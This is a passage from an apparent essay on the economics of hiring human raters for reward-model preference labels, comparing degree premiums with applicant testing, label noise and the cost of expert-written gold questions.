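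The first two gains are too small to be sure of, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the raters relabelled the sets. The 2.1-point gain from the tools and checking rules is much more convincing. It probably doesn't come from the AI assistants alone, because in a separate comparison, labels from AI models without human help raised the score by only 0.1 points.

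A company can easily overestimate the value of a credential if it gives its experts search tools, detailed guidelines and plenty of time, but gives its crowdworkers only two answers to choose between. The experts will look better even if their degrees add nothing. The company should test applicants with the tools they will have on the job.

### When the premium pays

Suppose ordinary raters earn $20 an hour, and raters with a certain degree earn $50, a premium of $30. A company tests 100 ordinary applicants at $20 each and hires the best ten for 200 hours each. The testing costs $2,000 for 2,000 hours of work, which adds $1 an hour. Paying the premium for those hours would cost $60,000. More generally:

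testing cost per hour = cost per applicant/(share hired × hours per person)

Paying the premium for a degree can still cost less than testing if very few people without the degree know enough to pass. If each person hired works 200 hours, testing costs $10 per hour of work when one applicant in 100 passes, and $30 when one in 300 does. Testing also costs more than the premium on short jobs, such as when one applicant in ten passes but each person hired works less than about seven hours. These comparisons assume that nearly everyone with the degree could do the job, because otherwise the company would have to test them too.

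Paying more for graduates may also be worthwhile if they do better work than the people who passed the test. Graduates cost $50 an hour, about 2.4 times the $21 for tested raters. Suppose the only difference in their work is that graduates flip 10% of labels at random and tested raters flip 20%. The company then needs about 1.9 times as many labels if it uses tested raters, but hiring them still costs less. If graduates flip only 5%, it needs about 2.6 times as many labels from tested raters, and hiring graduates costs less.

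More labels don't correct mistakes that most of the tested raters share, so the company has to weigh the cost of those mistakes against the premium for graduates. At ten comparisons an hour, the premium adds $3 to each comparison. If a wrong label about a drug costs the company $100 in later repairs, the premium pays for itself once graduates make three fewer mistakes per 100 comparisons. The company can only find out whether they do if the test includes hard questions about drugs.

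Writing those questions is probably the best use of expensive experts. If an expert charges $100 an hour and writes five gold questions in that time, 50 questions cost $1,000, or 50 cents for each of the 2,000 hours of rating. The company can't use the gold questions to choose the people who write them, so a licence or a record of relevant work is a sensible place to start. It can then have two or three experts answer each question separately, explain their answers and cite a source others can check.
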